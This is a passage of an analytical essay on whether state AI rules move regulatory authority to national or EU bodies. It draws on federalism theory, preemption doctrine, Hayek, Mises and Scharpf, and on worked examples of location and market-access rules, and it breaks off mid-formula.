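# Whether State and Regional AI Rules Shift Regulatory Power to National or International Bodies

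## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

A federal system gives at least two levels of government the power to make law for the same territory. *Federalism as an institutional doctrine* (Da Silva, 2023) describes federalism, in its simplest form, as a method of allocating the final say over subjects such as crime, health care and immigration. A founding constitution sets that allocation, but the allocation usually changes over time, and writers have argued since the late eighteenth century about why. One proposed cause is regulation by the lower level of government. "State" is the general word for any government below the national level with its own lawmaking power, so a Canadian province, a Swiss canton and a German Land are all states. The countries of the European Union (EU) are called "member states".

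The claim is that when states regulate an industry and cannot close their borders to one another, power to regulate that industry tends to move to the national or supranational level. The reasoning starts from an open internal market, an area whose parts may not block goods, services, capital or people coming from one another. A state that burdens its own producers must still admit the products of rivals elsewhere in the market who do not carry that burden, so its rule becomes hard to keep. People who want the rule, or who want relief from a patchwork of rules, then turn to the central government, which takes over the subject. This transfer of legal authority over a subject from a lower to a higher level of government is an upward shift.

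The economist Friedrich Hayek gave an early version of the argument in 1939, in an essay that the Foundation for Economic Education has republished (FEE's *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism* (2017)). He thought that even limits on child labor or working hours would be hard for a single state to carry out. He also expected his readers to infer that the federal government would take over whatever the states could no longer do, and he spent much of the essay arguing that it often could not. So the claim has a weak joint, and it helps to break it into three questions:

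- Do open borders weaken state rules?
- Does that weakening create demand for central rules?
- Does the demand end in a transfer of authority?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Demand for central rules can arise where state rules are strong. Verchick and Mendelson (2009), in *Preemption and Theories of Federalism*, note that regulated companies have often sought a single national regime because several layers of rules are expensive to follow and even to figure out. But such demand often fails to produce central rules.

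A federation can also centralize a subject for reasons that have little to do with what its states were regulating. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, draw twenty-three hypotheses from earlier research on why power moves toward or away from the central government. The possible causes include technological change, a more mobile population, wars, economic crises, party politics and the conduct of courts. A case therefore supports the claim only if the state rules came first and the people who pushed for the central rule were responding to them, or to the states' failure to sustain them.

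### How federations and the EU divide power

A federation divides power between a common government and the governments of its constituent territories, usually in a constitution. The US Constitution gives Congress particular powers, including power over commerce between the states, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. In practice, according to Verchick and Mendelson, federal and state governments both regulate in many, if not most, areas of law. When their laws conflict, valid federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause.

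The EU differs in where its powers come from. Under the principle of conferral, which Cuyvers, a scholar of EU law, quotes from the EU treaties, the Union acts only within the competences (the EU's word for legal powers) that the member states have given it. It cannot enlarge them without the member states' prior agreement, the Robert Schuman Foundation explains, and the Lisbon Treaty allows for handing some back. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sorts the powers into three main groups:

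- In exclusive areas, such as the customs union, only the EU legislates.
- In shared areas, which include the single market, the environment and consumer protection, member states may legislate only where the EU has not already acted or has decided that it will not.
- In supporting areas, such as education and culture, the EU may assist but may not pass laws that interfere with those of the member states.

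Two further principles limit how the EU uses its powers. In areas where both the EU and national governments can act, the EU may do so only if it would be more effective (subsidiarity). EU action may also go no further than the treaties' aims require (proportionality).

Scholars do not quite agree on what to call the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the present EU as a hybrid. An earlier edition said many would call it a confederation, a looser union whose members typically can leave, delegate limited authority to the center, and can veto many decisions. Hybrid seems the better word because the EU resembles a federation in one respect. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf points out that the European Court of Justice established early on that EU law has direct effect and takes precedence over national law (Scharpf (1996), in *A New Social Contract?*).

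These differences affect how power moves upward. The US Congress often holds a broad power long before it uses it, so it can move a subject to the national level by passing an ordinary statute. In the EU, a subject outside the treaties stays with the member states until all of them agree to move it. In areas where the EU and its member states share power, however, EU legislation displaces national lawmaking without a treaty change. Much then depends on how far the EU's existing powers extend, a question Cuyvers calls crucial.

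### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. Suppose a state requires every delivery drone to carry a state license, and the national legislature then passes a law allowing only the national aviation office to license drones. The state requirement loses its force, even if nobody repeals it.

A legislature can displace a lower government's law without saying so. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer for members of the US Congress, describes the forms of preemption that American courts recognize. In express preemption, a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. In implied preemption, judges infer the displacement, either because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state additions (field preemption) or because the two laws conflict (conflict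 preemption). Laws conflict when nobody could obey both, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. Courts have at times presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it made that purpose clear, but the Supreme Court has applied the presumption unevenly, and in 2016 it stopped applying it to statutes with an express preemption clause. An American state can therefore lose authority because a judge interprets a federal statute as displacing state law, even if the statute's drafters never discussed the question.

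How much authority a state loses depends on whether the central rule is a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. If national law requires every electric heater to switch itself off within eight hours, a state may require four hours but may not allow twelve. A ceiling prevents states from requiring more. If national law provides that no state may require a heater to switch off sooner than eight hours, the four-hour rule is void. A legislature that enacts both creates a single uniform standard.

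Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that regulatory floors and ceilings differ in kind. A floor only partly displaces state choice and leaves other regulators free to act if the central standard proves poor or outdated. A ceiling puts the whole decision in one institution at one time, which is why he prefers to call it a "unitary federal choice". Defenders of ceilings answer that this is an advantage, because manufacturers can plan around a rule that no other government will disturb. Whichever side is right, a ceiling shifts much more power upward than a floor set at the same level, because it takes away the states' power to go beyond the minimum.

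### Who makes the law and who applies it

Dardanelli and colleagues divide a state's authority in a policy field into legislative autonomy, its control over primary lawmaking, and administrative autonomy, the degree to which it carries out the central government's laws as well as its own. They grade each in twenty-two policy fields on a seven-point scale, from 1 (exclusively the central government) to 7 (exclusively the states). The grades rest partly on the coders' judgment, which outside experts checked.

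The two grades can differ widely. In some federations the central government writes most of the important law and the states do most of the work of applying it. Member states apply EU law even in areas where only the EU may legislate. American states issue permits under several federal environmental programs, although the Supreme Court does not let Congress compel state officials to run a federal program, which it calls "commandeering". A state can still soften or frustrate a central policy through the choices it makes in applying it. Dardanelli and colleagues nevertheless treat this as the less consequential kind of autonomy. That ranking seems right for this claim, because the claim concerns the power to decide what the rule is. A state that once wrote its own factory code and now inspects factories under a national one has lost lawmaking authority, even if it does as much inspection work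 as before.

### Four stages of an upward shift

There are four stages between a complaint about state rules and a working central regime, and a case can stop at any of them. The heater rule is again the example.

| Stage | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Firms, states, officials or campaigners ask for a central rule | Heater makers call for one national standard |
| Formal proposal | Someone entitled to start the lawmaking process puts forward a text | A legislator introduces a heater bill |
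| Enactment | The higher level adopts the rule and it takes legal force | The legislature passes the bill and it comes into effect |
| Enforcement | The higher level makes firms or states comply | National inspectors order a recall |

A case's score is the furthest stage it has reached. Authority shifts at enactment, and earlier stages count only as pressure. Even a constitutional amendment may not shift authority, because one that gives the center a new power typically changes little until a legislature uses it, as Dardanelli and colleagues observe. Where states apply the central law, a case reaches the enforcement stage only if the center can and does correct a state that applies it badly.

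Power can also shift upward without passing through a legislature, as when a high court restricts what states may do or a national government signs a treaty on a subject its states used to control. Either change belongs at the enactment stage once it binds the states. Conditional grants are harder to classify. A central government can attach conditions to grants its states depend on, and Dardanelli and colleagues count growth in such grants as centralization. But conditional grants alone are not an upward shift in the strict sense, because the states keep their legal authority, even if they may feel unable to use it.

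### Three possible outcomes

If open borders weaken state AI rules, authority may move to national or international bodies, as the claim predicts. It may also stay with the states, either because their rules withstand open borders better than the theory suggests or because those bodies decline to act. Or AI may end up with no effective regulator.

Hayek expected this last outcome to occur often, and he welcomed it. He reasoned that a federation's members differ in wealth and outlook, and that people will not readily make sacrifices for distant strangers, so members will often fail to agree on central rules. Some economic policies would have to be conducted "by the federation or by nobody at all". He wanted the central government to be able to stop states from interfering with the common market even where it had no power to act in their place.

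Scharpf found a similar gap in the EU of the 1990s and regretted it. The Commission and the Court could strike down national barriers to trade without asking the member governments, but common rules needed broad agreement among them. The likely result was a "competency gap" in which national governments had lost room to act and the EU could not agree to fill it. His account is the more careful of the two because it also explains why the EU had adopted strict rules in several fields. He argued that governments can usually agree on product standards because differing standards split a market they all want to keep unified. They disagree over rules on how firms produce because the added costs hurt poorer members most.

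A gap can also be deliberate. *Null Preemption* (Nash, 2010) uses that term for cases where the federal government displaces state law without setting a standard of its own. In the heater example, a national law would forbid all state rules on automatic switches and contain none itself. Nash thinks this is seldom justified, but he makes an exception where state rules would impose substantial costs on other states and a national rule would cost more than it is worth. Null preemption can also result from delay, when an agency has the exclusive power to regulate but has not yet used it.

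Null preemption is hard to score because a central law has removed the states' authority, but no central rule on the industry exists. It counts as both a transfer of the power to decide and a failure to regulate, so a single score would hide one or the other. Cases with no central law are just as easy to misread, because the statute book looks the same whether the states are regulating successfully or have given up. Only the conduct of firms can distinguish the two.

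### Models, compute and uses

Rules on artificial intelligence attach to three different things, and a state's hold on each may differ.

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers produce it by training, in which a program repeatedly makes predictions about a huge body of text, images or other data, checks them against the data, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Anyone with the finished file and suitable computers can copy and run it. A model-level rule sets requirements for how developers train, test, document or release a model. For example, a state might require every developer to test a new model for its ability to help with a cyberattack and publish the results before release.

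Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Most of it is in data centers, large buildings full of computers with the electricity supply and cooling they need. A compute rule applies to the chips, the data centers, the electricity or the cloud services through which companies rent out these computers. For example, a state might require the owner of any new data center above a certain size to pay for the power lines it needs.

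A use-level rule governs what people and organizations do with an AI system once they have it. For example, a state might require an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants to tell the applicants and offer them a review by a person.

One statute can contain all three kinds of duty, so each duty needs its own score. A national law could set a ceiling on model-level rules and leave hiring rules to the states, and the debate in the US Congress over state AI laws is partly about which ones to displace. The duties also differ in how companies can escape them. A developer can train a model in one state and offer it in every other. A company can choose where to build its next data center but cannot easily move an existing one. An employer who wants to hire people in a state has to deal with them there.

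## Why open borders weaken a state's rules

A company that can leave a state and still sell to its residents can escape some of that state's rules but not others. Hayek's 1939 essay deals mostly with the rules it can escape. He was writing about a possible federation of democracies and thought its supporters had overlooked how much free movement between members would limit what each member's government could do.

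### Hayek's argument

In the essay that FEE republished, Hayek argued that if goods, people and money cross internal borders freely, the federation is one market, and a product's price differs from place to place only by the cost of transport. A state can then no longer help its farmers or mill owners by restricting supply, because buyers will order from another state. It can still subsidize them, but only with money raised through ordinary taxes. Hayek listed British schemes of the time that federation would rule out, including protection for sugar, milk, bacon, cotton yarn and coal.

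A change in the wages or profits available in one state affects the supply of labor and capital in all the others, so a state has to avoid taxes that would drive either away.

Hayek granted that a state in a federation could still control the quality of goods and how they were produced. But if it could not keep out goods from other states, any burden it placed on a local industry would put that industry at a serious disadvantage against competitors elsewhere in the federation. Prices would be set across the whole federation and would not rise to cover the burden, so local producers would have to absorb the cost or stop producing. He said that experience in existing federations confirmed this for child labor and working hours, but he gave no cases or figures, so the essay is more useful as reasoning than as evidence.

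The reasoning depends on the state being unable to exclude outside goods, so it applies better to rules on production methods than to rules on quality. A limit on working hours binds only the state's own factories, while a quality standard usually applies to everything on sale there, including goods from outside. Hayek mentioned both kinds of rule in one sentence and did not pursue the difference. Later in the essay, though, he complained that states in existing federations could get all the effects of a tariff through sanitary regulations, inspection requirements and fees. He evidently thought that a state's rules on what people could sell there were, if anything, too strong.

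### A rule that adds 5 percent to costs

A location rule binds only activity carried out inside a state, such as building or running a plant there, while a market-access rule binds everyone who sells or offers something in the state, wherever they made it.

Suppose an electric heater costs $100 to make anywhere in a federation, including a normal profit, and transport is free. Makers sell 2 million heaters a year at $100 each. One state's factories make 100,000 of them, and its residents buy 200,000. The state adopts a rule that adds 5 percent to the cost of a heater. This could be a location rule, such as a ban on night shifts in heater factories, or a market-access rule, such as a requirement that every heater sold in the state have an automatic switch.

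| | Location rule | Market-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Heaters affected | 100,000 made in the state | 200,000 sold in the state |
| Local maker's cost, selling at home | $105 | $105 |
| Local maker's cost, selling elsewhere | $105 | $100 |
| Outside maker's cost, selling in the state | $100 | $105 |
| Price in the state | $100 | $105 |
| Yearly cost if quantities stay the same | $500,000, paid by local producers | $1,000,000, paid by local buyers |
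| Saving from moving a factory out | $5 per heater | None |

Under the location rule, local makers cannot charge $105, because their customers can buy the same heater from another state for $100. They lose $5 on every heater, including those they sell elsewhere. The owners bear this loss first, since they have already spent their money on buildings and machines. When the machines wear out, the owners will not replace them in that state unless some other cost falls. If wages account for $40 of each heater, a pay cut of 12.5 percent would cover the $5. Over time, the cost passes from owners to workers or landowners, or production moves. A state that made half of the federation's heaters could raise the price everywhere and pass part of the cost on to buyers, but a state that makes only a few cannot.

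The market-access rule adds the same $5, but to every seller, so the price in the state rises to $105 and the state's residents pay the increase. A local maker saves nothing by moving across the border, because the heaters it ships back still need the switch. Some customers won't buy a heater at the higher price. A 5 percent drop in sales would be 10,000 heaters, but local and outside makers would both lose customers, so the rule gives neither an advantage.

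Hayek's argument therefore holds for location rules but largely fails for market-access rules. It still applies in part to market-access rules because residents may shop across the border and sellers may leave the market. Sellers are most likely to leave a small state when compliance has a large fixed cost. If the switch required a $2 million redesign, the cost spread over one year's sales would be $100 per heater for a maker who sells 20,000 in the state, but only $10 for one who sells 200,000. A populous state can therefore impose requirements that would cause sellers to leave a small state.

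### What a state may demand of outside goods

A state would gain much by turning all its location rules into market-access rules, but common-market law may not allow this. *Community and Autonomy* (Scharpf, 2010) borrows a distinction from environmental law between product rules and process rules. Product rules concern the good itself, such as its safety, while process rules concern how people made it, including the factory's emissions and the workers' hours and pay.

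The EU treaties allow a member state to keep out goods on grounds such as the protection of health, but not because of how the producer made them. Scharpf points out that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls, and that a car is the same whether or not its builders had paid sick leave. In the EU he describes, a product rule could usually work as a market-access rule, while a process rule remained a location rule. Hayek's examples, child labor and working hours, both concern process, so they are the kind that best supports his argument.

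How well a state's rule survives open borders depends partly on what the wider union lets the state require of outside firms. A change in union law can extend a rule from domestic firms to every firm operating in the state. Under the EU's rules on services in the 1990s, a building firm could work in another member state while applying the wages and social insurance of its home country. This attracted firms from Portugal, Britain and Ireland and damaged the construction industries of Germany, France and Austria. *Balancing Positive and Negative Integration* (Scharpf, 1997) describes how the member governments agreed on a remedy in December 1996, after years of negotiation. A country could now require every firm operating on its territory to pay at least the minimum wages that generally applied there.

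### Why firms often stay

A firm may stay even where a location rule puts it at a disadvantage. Suppose a factory makes 20,000 of the heaters a year and loses $100,000 a year to the night-shift rule. If moving would cost $1.5 million and the owner can borrow at 8 percent, the interest alone would be $120,000 a year, so the owner does better to stay and accept a lower profit. An investor choosing a site for a new factory has no moving cost to avoid and, if building costs are equal, will build elsewhere. The cost of moving therefore delays the effect Hayek described, possibly by decades where plants last a long time, but does not remove it.

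Skills and productivity are a more serious objection, because they can cancel the effect. If experienced workers and nearby suppliers let the state's factories make a heater for $92, a 5 percent burden raises the cost to $96.60, and the state is still the cheapest place to make heaters. Real economies can differ far more than this. Scharpf cites a survey by the Swedish employers' association, which found that an hour of industrial labor in 1993 cost 33 Swedish kronor in Portugal, 56 in Greece and 204 in Germany. All three countries belonged to the same market, but German industry could pay six times the Portuguese rate because its average productivity was much higher.

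Scharpf concluded that regulatory competition is strongest between places with similar productivity that make similar goods. Germany had less to fear from Portugal than from another rich country that could make the same machine tools equally well. This corrects Hayek, who wrote as if any burden were serious. A state with an advantage can give up part of it to adopt stricter rules, although it must still consider what its closest rivals do.

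### The disputed race to the bottom

The idea of a race to the bottom extends the argument from one state and its firms to the reactions of other states. Suppose two states both want to keep children out of their mills, but each fears losing mills more than it dislikes child labor. If both ban child labor, neither loses mills to the other, but if only one does, investors prefer its neighbor. Each state therefore has a reason to allow child labor whatever the other does, and both end up allowing it even though both would prefer a shared ban. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Scharpf warned that it could leave every competing country with less protection than any of them preferred.

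He also thought it had already happened in America, where competition of this kind had prevented the states from adopting child labor rules in the first third of the twentieth century. That claim is too strong, because twenty-eight states had enacted child labor laws by the end of the nineteenth century, and the New England states had begun much earlier.

Alabama fits his account better. According to the history site Bunk, a state law limiting the ages and hours of children working in mines and manufacturing took effect in 1887. In 1889 the legislature exempted two counties that had textile mills. Alabama remained an outlier among the southern states until the winter of 1894, when it removed the law to secure a factory from one of the largest New England textile companies. The law had a reputation for being weak and unenforceable, so its removal can hardly have saved the company much. The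 state may have wanted to signal its attitude to future regulation as much as to cut costs.

Massachusetts, however, went on regulating labor while southern states were courting its mill owners. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money (2014), a blog that covers labor history, the textile workers of Chicopee, Massachusetts, had about 2,000 union members by 1903, and their unions had won a growing set of state labor laws. Competition was also not the only reason southern states were reluctant to regulate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *History of child labor in the United States* describes opponents of regulation who denied that there was a problem and praised the virtues of putting children to work. People who believed that would have opposed a child labor ban even if every other state had one.

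In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (1999), the economic historian Carolyn Moehling studied whether the state laws worked. She compared states that had set a minimum age of fourteen for factory work with states that had not. She also compared the employment of thirteen-year-olds, whom the limit covered, with that of fourteen-year-olds, whom it did not, before and after a state adopted it. An effective law should have reduced work more among thirteen-year-olds. She concluded that state laws accounted for very little, if any, of the fall in child labor between 1880 and 1930.

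Moehling's finding that the laws had such a small effect is consistent with a race to the bottom, in which fear of losing mills kept states from passing or enforcing strong laws. It is just as consistent with states banning something that employers were already giving up as machines and adult workers replaced children. Her comparison does not show why the effect was so small. It does count against the simple account that states had effective bans until mobile capital undermined them.

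The European figures are also hard to interpret as a race to the bottom. Using data for 1993 and 1994, Scharpf compared national income per person with the share of national income that each country spent on social programs. Among the twelve countries that made up the EU before its 1995 enlargement, the two were very closely related, with richer countries spending a larger share. Across the industrial countries as a whole, there was practically no such relationship. If open borders had already forced welfare states down to a common minimum, the richer EU members should not have been spending a larger share. However, figures from one period cannot show whether spending was rising or falling, and Scharpf's paper also lists cuts from those years. Germany and Sweden reduced sick pay, and France lowered employers' social insurance contributions. Scharpf interpreted these cuts as countries responding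 to one another, but the countries were also short of money and had high unemployment, so they might have made some of the cuts anyway.

Open borders can discourage states from adopting new rules, even if no state repeals an existing one. Scharpf wrote that even without a race to the bottom, the loss of competitiveness had become a "killer argument" against any country's proposal to adopt stricter factory pollution rules or higher green taxes on its own. This effect is very hard to measure, because a rule that nobody dares to propose leaves no record. Still, it fits the evidence better than a general collapse of rules does, since states with location rules often keep them and the pressure mainly discourages new ones.

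### Where the lost power goes

Ludwig von Mises, like Hayek a free-market Austrian economist, was sure that the central government would take over whatever the states could no longer do. He made the argument in *Omnipotent Government* (Mises, 1944), in a chapter on plans for peace after the war. The American and Swiss federations, he wrote, dated from a time when governments left business alone, which made it simple to divide powers between two levels. Once governments began to intervene, no state could raise production costs on its own without trade barriers to protect its industry, so intervention had to be national. Mises wrote that the absence of internal trade barriers "shifts the political center of gravity to the federal government", and that the states and cantons had become little more than provinces.

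The heater example does not show that raising costs in a territory open to outside competition is "impossible", as Mises claimed. A state can raise them if its factories are productive enough, if its workers accept lower pay, or if the rule applies equally to outside sellers. Mises also asserted that Washington and Berne had gained power with each step of intervention, but he did not trace any particular power from a failed state rule to a federal one. War or economic crisis might have caused the same growth in power.

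Hayek had looked at the same two federations five years earlier but had a different worry. He thought the separate policies of American states and Swiss cantons were gradually breaking up the common market, and he blamed progressives for supporting state laws whenever they could not get federal ones. He also did not expect the central government to gain every power the states lost, because even a limit on working hours that people in a rich region demand may harm the same kind of people in a poor region, who may oppose it violently.

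The two men were closer on unions of nations than on existing federations. Mises believed that if the Western democracies removed their trade barriers and kept intervening in business, they would have to hand practically all power to a common authority. The US president and the British prime minister would become something like provincial governors. He did not expect either country to remove its barriers on those terms. He predicted that workers in high-wage countries would call competition from low-wage countries unfair, but would also refuse the free migration that could raise wages in those countries.

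#### Removing barriers and agreeing on rules

Scharpf explained why a union might remove national rules without creating common ones to replace them. He distinguished negative integration, the removal of national obstacles to trade, from positive integration, the creation of common rules. When governments could not agree on common standards in the late 1970s, the European Court of Justice continued negative integration by disallowing national rules that it classed as hidden trade barriers. Governments can correct the Court's reading of the treaties only by amending them, and every member state must ratify the amendment. In *The asymmetry of European integration*, Scharpf argued that such judge-made law suits liberal market economies well enough but tends to undermine the institutions of more heavily regulated ones.

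Positive integration needs a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the consent of at least a large majority of governments. For process rules that consent is hard to get. Scharpf ranked the outcomes for rich and poor members, with air pollution from industry as his example:

| Outcome | Rich members | Poor members |
|---|---|---|
| Common high standard | Best | Worst |
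| No common standard | Second | Best |
| Common low standard | Worst | Second |

A high common standard would put many of the poor members' less productive factories out of business, while a low one would also apply to the rich members and let their more productive factories compete at lower cost. The poor members therefore prefer no common rule, and they have enough votes to block one. States can escape a prisoner's dilemma through a binding agreement if they want the same rule and hold back only because they fear one another, but states at very different levels of wealth may not want the same rule. Scharpf suggested two standards, a strict one for rich countries and a cheaper one for poor countries, so that the countries in each group could at least stop undercutting one another.

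Scharpf (1988) had already given a more general account of such deadlocks in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, which compared the European Community, the EU's forerunner, with West Germany, where the Länder governments vote on federal laws through the upper house. In the trap, lower governments take part directly in central decisions, and those decisions need their unanimous or nearly unanimous consent. If the governments bargain for their own advantage, they tend to produce poor policy. They also tend to keep the arrangement, because each prefers its veto to either stronger central power or a breakup of the union.

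State governments in the United States have no such vote in Washington. Voters elect Congress and the president, who can adopt a federal law over the states' objections. If Scharpf is right, the same failure of state rules should lead to central legislation more readily in the United States than in the EU. He later limited the claim, accepting that governments with overlapping interests can reach agreement despite their vetoes and can sometimes compensate the losers. The trap also does not apply where a body such as the Court can act alone.

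Some scholars now think Scharpf's picture of the EU is out of date. *Revisiting the Asymmetry Thesis*, a 2023 paper on EU law and politics, contends that negative integration has weakened, positive integration has grown stronger, and EU law now gives more weight to non-economic aims. Van den Brink, Dawson and Zglinski (2025), in *Alive and kicking or barely alive?*, add that the thesis has become hard to falsify. Scharpf himself had noticed the Court becoming more cautious in the 1990s. It declined to strike down national rules on how shops market products, and it accepted that a postal monopoly might be justified if the monopoly paid for rural service.

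If the critics are right, today's EU is closer to what Mises predicted, with common rules now covering more of what national rules no longer cover. But their evidence comes mainly from the internal market, and the 2023 paper does not claim that the EU has become a "social market economy". Hayek's expectation that neither level of government would act is harder to dismiss for welfare and industrial relations, where Scharpf found that member states differed most.

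## Who asks for central rules, and when

When open borders weaken a state rule, regulation moves to the national level only if somebody asks for a central rule, and the people who ask seldom want the same one. Campaigners whose state is losing factories want a national minimum standard. A company that has to follow ten state rules wants a limit on how strict states can be. A state downwind of another state's chimneys mainly wants its neighbor to stop polluting. Some of these requests do not depend on open borders.

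### States and campaigners who want a floor

The demand that best fits the claim comes from states that have or want a location rule and fear that factories will leave. A central floor raises costs for rivals elsewhere, so factories have less reason to move. DeShazo and Freeman (2007) describe how this worked for air pollution in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, an article on American climate policy. Officials in heavily polluted states felt pressure from voters to clean up the air but feared that other states would compete for industry with weaker standards, so they led the call for federal minimum standards. Campaigners have a further reason to join such officials, because one victory in the national legislature covers every state, including those where they would have lost.

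DeShazo and Freeman do not think either this fear or pollution that crosses state borders can fully explain the American environmental laws of the early 1970s, although such pollution does create its own demand for central rules.

### States harmed by their neighbors

A spillover is an effect of one state's conduct or rules on people outside that state. If a factory's waste drifts into the next state, the factory's own state tends to do too little about it, because it would bear the cost of a cleanup while outsiders enjoyed much of the benefit. The harmed state cannot legislate for its neighbor, so it would have reason to ask the central government for rules even if factories could not move.

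Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much American law. A 1963 federal study found very high water quality in the main body of Lake Michigan and problems only along its southwestern shore. Most people who used the dirty beaches near Chicago, Detroit and Cleveland lived in those cities. Johnston acknowledges exceptions, such as waste from plants in Gary, Indiana, that polluted beaches in Illinois.

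States can also deal with a spillover among themselves. Between 1936 and 1942, an interstate commission for the Delaware River persuaded riverside communities to spend more than $10 million on sewage systems. The river still smelled so bad during the Second World War that steamship crews quit after one night aboard. But Philadelphia began an $80 million sewer program in 1946, 26 years before the federal clean water law of 1972.

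### Voters who want to bind other states

In *Federal mandates by popular demand* (2000), the economists Jacques Crémer and Thomas Palfrey found a source of demand for central rules that does not depend on factories moving or smoke drifting between states. In their model, every voter has a preferred level of some policy. Each state can choose its own level, but the federation may first set a minimum.

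Suppose three states have five voters each, and each voter prefers a certain percentage cut in factory smoke. Without a central rule, each state adopts the preference of its median voter, the one in the middle.

| State | Cuts its voters prefer (percent) | State's own choice | Result with a floor of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Middle | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 40 |
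| High | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 | 60 |

Now all fifteen voters name the federal floor they would like, and the median proposal wins. A voter in the high state who wants 70 can safely name 70, because a floor of 60 or less changes nothing in her state and a slightly higher one would bring it closer to what she wants. The voter in the low state who wants 40 names 40, because a federal floor could give him the level his neighbors refused. The median of the fifteen proposals is 40.

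That floor changes policy only in the low state. Of the five voters there, three end up with a policy further from what they wanted, one is as far away as before, and one gets the policy he wanted. Nobody in the other two states gains. In this sense, Crémer and Palfrey conclude that voters choose mandates that are too strict. Their companion paper, *Federal Mandates with Local Agenda Setters* (2000), finds the opposite tendency for ceilings, which voters set too low.

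The example depends heavily on people voting for a floor that does not affect them. If the choice were between a floor of 40 and no floor, and the ten voters in the middle and high states did not vote, the low state would reject the floor by three votes to one. Outsiders would need only a small reason to vote, such as a little smoke from across the border or the fear of losing a factory. When Crémer and Palfrey (2002) added spillovers in *An Equilibrium Model of Federal Mandates*, they found that a floor always increased the total amount of cleanup. If the spillovers were small, however, voters set the floor so high that the federation was worse off than with no floor. States that wanted a lot of cleanup could do less of it themselves, because they benefited from the efforts of others.

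Demand of this kind can arise even if every state can keep its own rules. A researcher who sees only the federal minimum standard could easily mistake it for a response to open borders.

### Older industrial states and their rivals

Johnston, a legal scholar, builds on Crémer and Palfrey's result by giving the outsiders a strong reason to vote. He argues that the older industrial states of the US used federal air pollution law to burden the less developed states that were competing with them for factories.

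By 1970, he argues, states and cities with serious pollution were already acting against it. When the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published draft air quality standards in 1971, environmentalists in California, Massachusetts and Colorado complained that their own states had adopted stricter ones. A federal minimum therefore added little cost in such states, but it raised costs in parts of the South and West that were attracting industry with cheap land and labor. Factory owners and workers in the older states could support it alongside environmentalists. A minority in the less developed states who wanted to keep the countryside as it was, but could not win in their own states, could also support it.

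His best evidence is the fight over Prevention of Significant Deterioration, a program Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1977. Anyone building a major new source of pollution in an area that already met the federal standards had to install the best available controls and show, with computer models, that the plant would not make the air much worse. Organizations representing cities and mayors backed the program. Their brief in an earlier Supreme Court case argued that it "removes the possibility of economic coercion between competing regions". In the Senate, southern conservative Democrats and senators from Appalachian coal states and western energy states supported a moratorium on the program. Senators from the eastern, central and Pacific states defeated the moratorium.

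The mayors' argument fits Johnston's account, but it also fits the fear of a race to the bottom, because a city might ask for strict rules elsewhere either to get clean air or to hold back its rivals. The two explanations differ on why the less developed states had weaker rules. Those states may have feared losing factories, or, as Johnston thinks, they may have preferred growth because they were poorer and their air was still clean.

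The program's effect is also uncertain. The 1977 law demanded stricter controls on new plants in dirty areas than in clean ones, and later research found that more plants then opened in the clean areas. This counts against the idea that the law protected old industrial regions. Johnston replies that the comparison should be with what would have happened without the federal rules in clean areas, and he acknowledges that no study had made such a before-and-after comparison.

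On water pollution, industrial areas asked for federal money more than for federal authority. According to Johnston, Detroit and Cleveland made clear that they would improve their sewage treatment only if they received the federal subsidies they had been promised. The 1972 law paid 75 percent of the cost of building municipal treatment plants that met its requirements. It passed the Senate 86 to 0 and the House 380 to 14. The federal government also gained power to set standards, but local sewage authorities still wrote and enforced the permits for factories that used their sewers.

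If Johnston is right, these laws show the reverse of one step in the claim, because power moved to the federal government from states whose rules were working. As claimed, state rules came before federal ones, and competition between states created demand for federal rules.

### Firms that want a ceiling

Defensive preemption is an industry's request for one central rule to escape strict or differing state rules. The legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian gave the standard account of it in 1985. As DeShazo and Freeman recount, the three argued that the first significant federal air pollution laws came partly from two industries, car makers and producers of soft coal. Both faced the threat of inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws and wanted uniform federal standards to displace those laws. The argument challenged the belief that such statutes come simply from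 a well-intentioned Congress.

A state's tailpipe standard is a market-access rule, so a car maker cannot escape it by moving its factory. Likewise, a coal producer cannot escape a state's restrictions on power plant fuel by relocating. Defensive preemption is therefore a separate route to central power, and it works best for the rules that Hayek's argument applies to least.

Roderick Hills, another legal scholar, thinks this demand can improve national lawmaking. Hills (2007) observes in *Against Preemption* that members of Congress often prefer to avoid divisive subjects. Campaigners may lack the influence to force a subject onto the agenda, but large firms usually have it. A state rule gives those firms a reason to bring the subject to Congress, where they have to bargain in public with the people who want regulation. Hills therefore wants judges to be slow to find preemption in unclear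 statutes, because a firm that can get rid of a state rule in court has no need to go to Congress.

Firms can also get around Congress if a federal agency's regulations displace state law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major importance. Barsa and Dana (2024), in *Major Questions Doctrine's Upside*, think this decision may be an especially powerful precedent against preemption by agency rule, though they do not endorse the decision itself. If courts accept their argument, more firms will have to take their complaints to Congress, as Hills would like.

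Hills's argument explains why Congress would take up a subject. It gives less reason to expect Congress to pass a law, since firms can get a bill on the agenda and still lack the votes to pass it.

### What state rules cost a firm

Whether a firm wants a central rule depends on how many different state rules it faces, how strict they are, and what it expects the central government to do. A small model makes the trade-off visible. Suppose a heater maker sells in every state and builds all its heaters to the strictest state standard, because separate production lines would cost too much. Its yearly cost is

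**cost of state rules = (*f* × *n*) + (*c* × *s*)**

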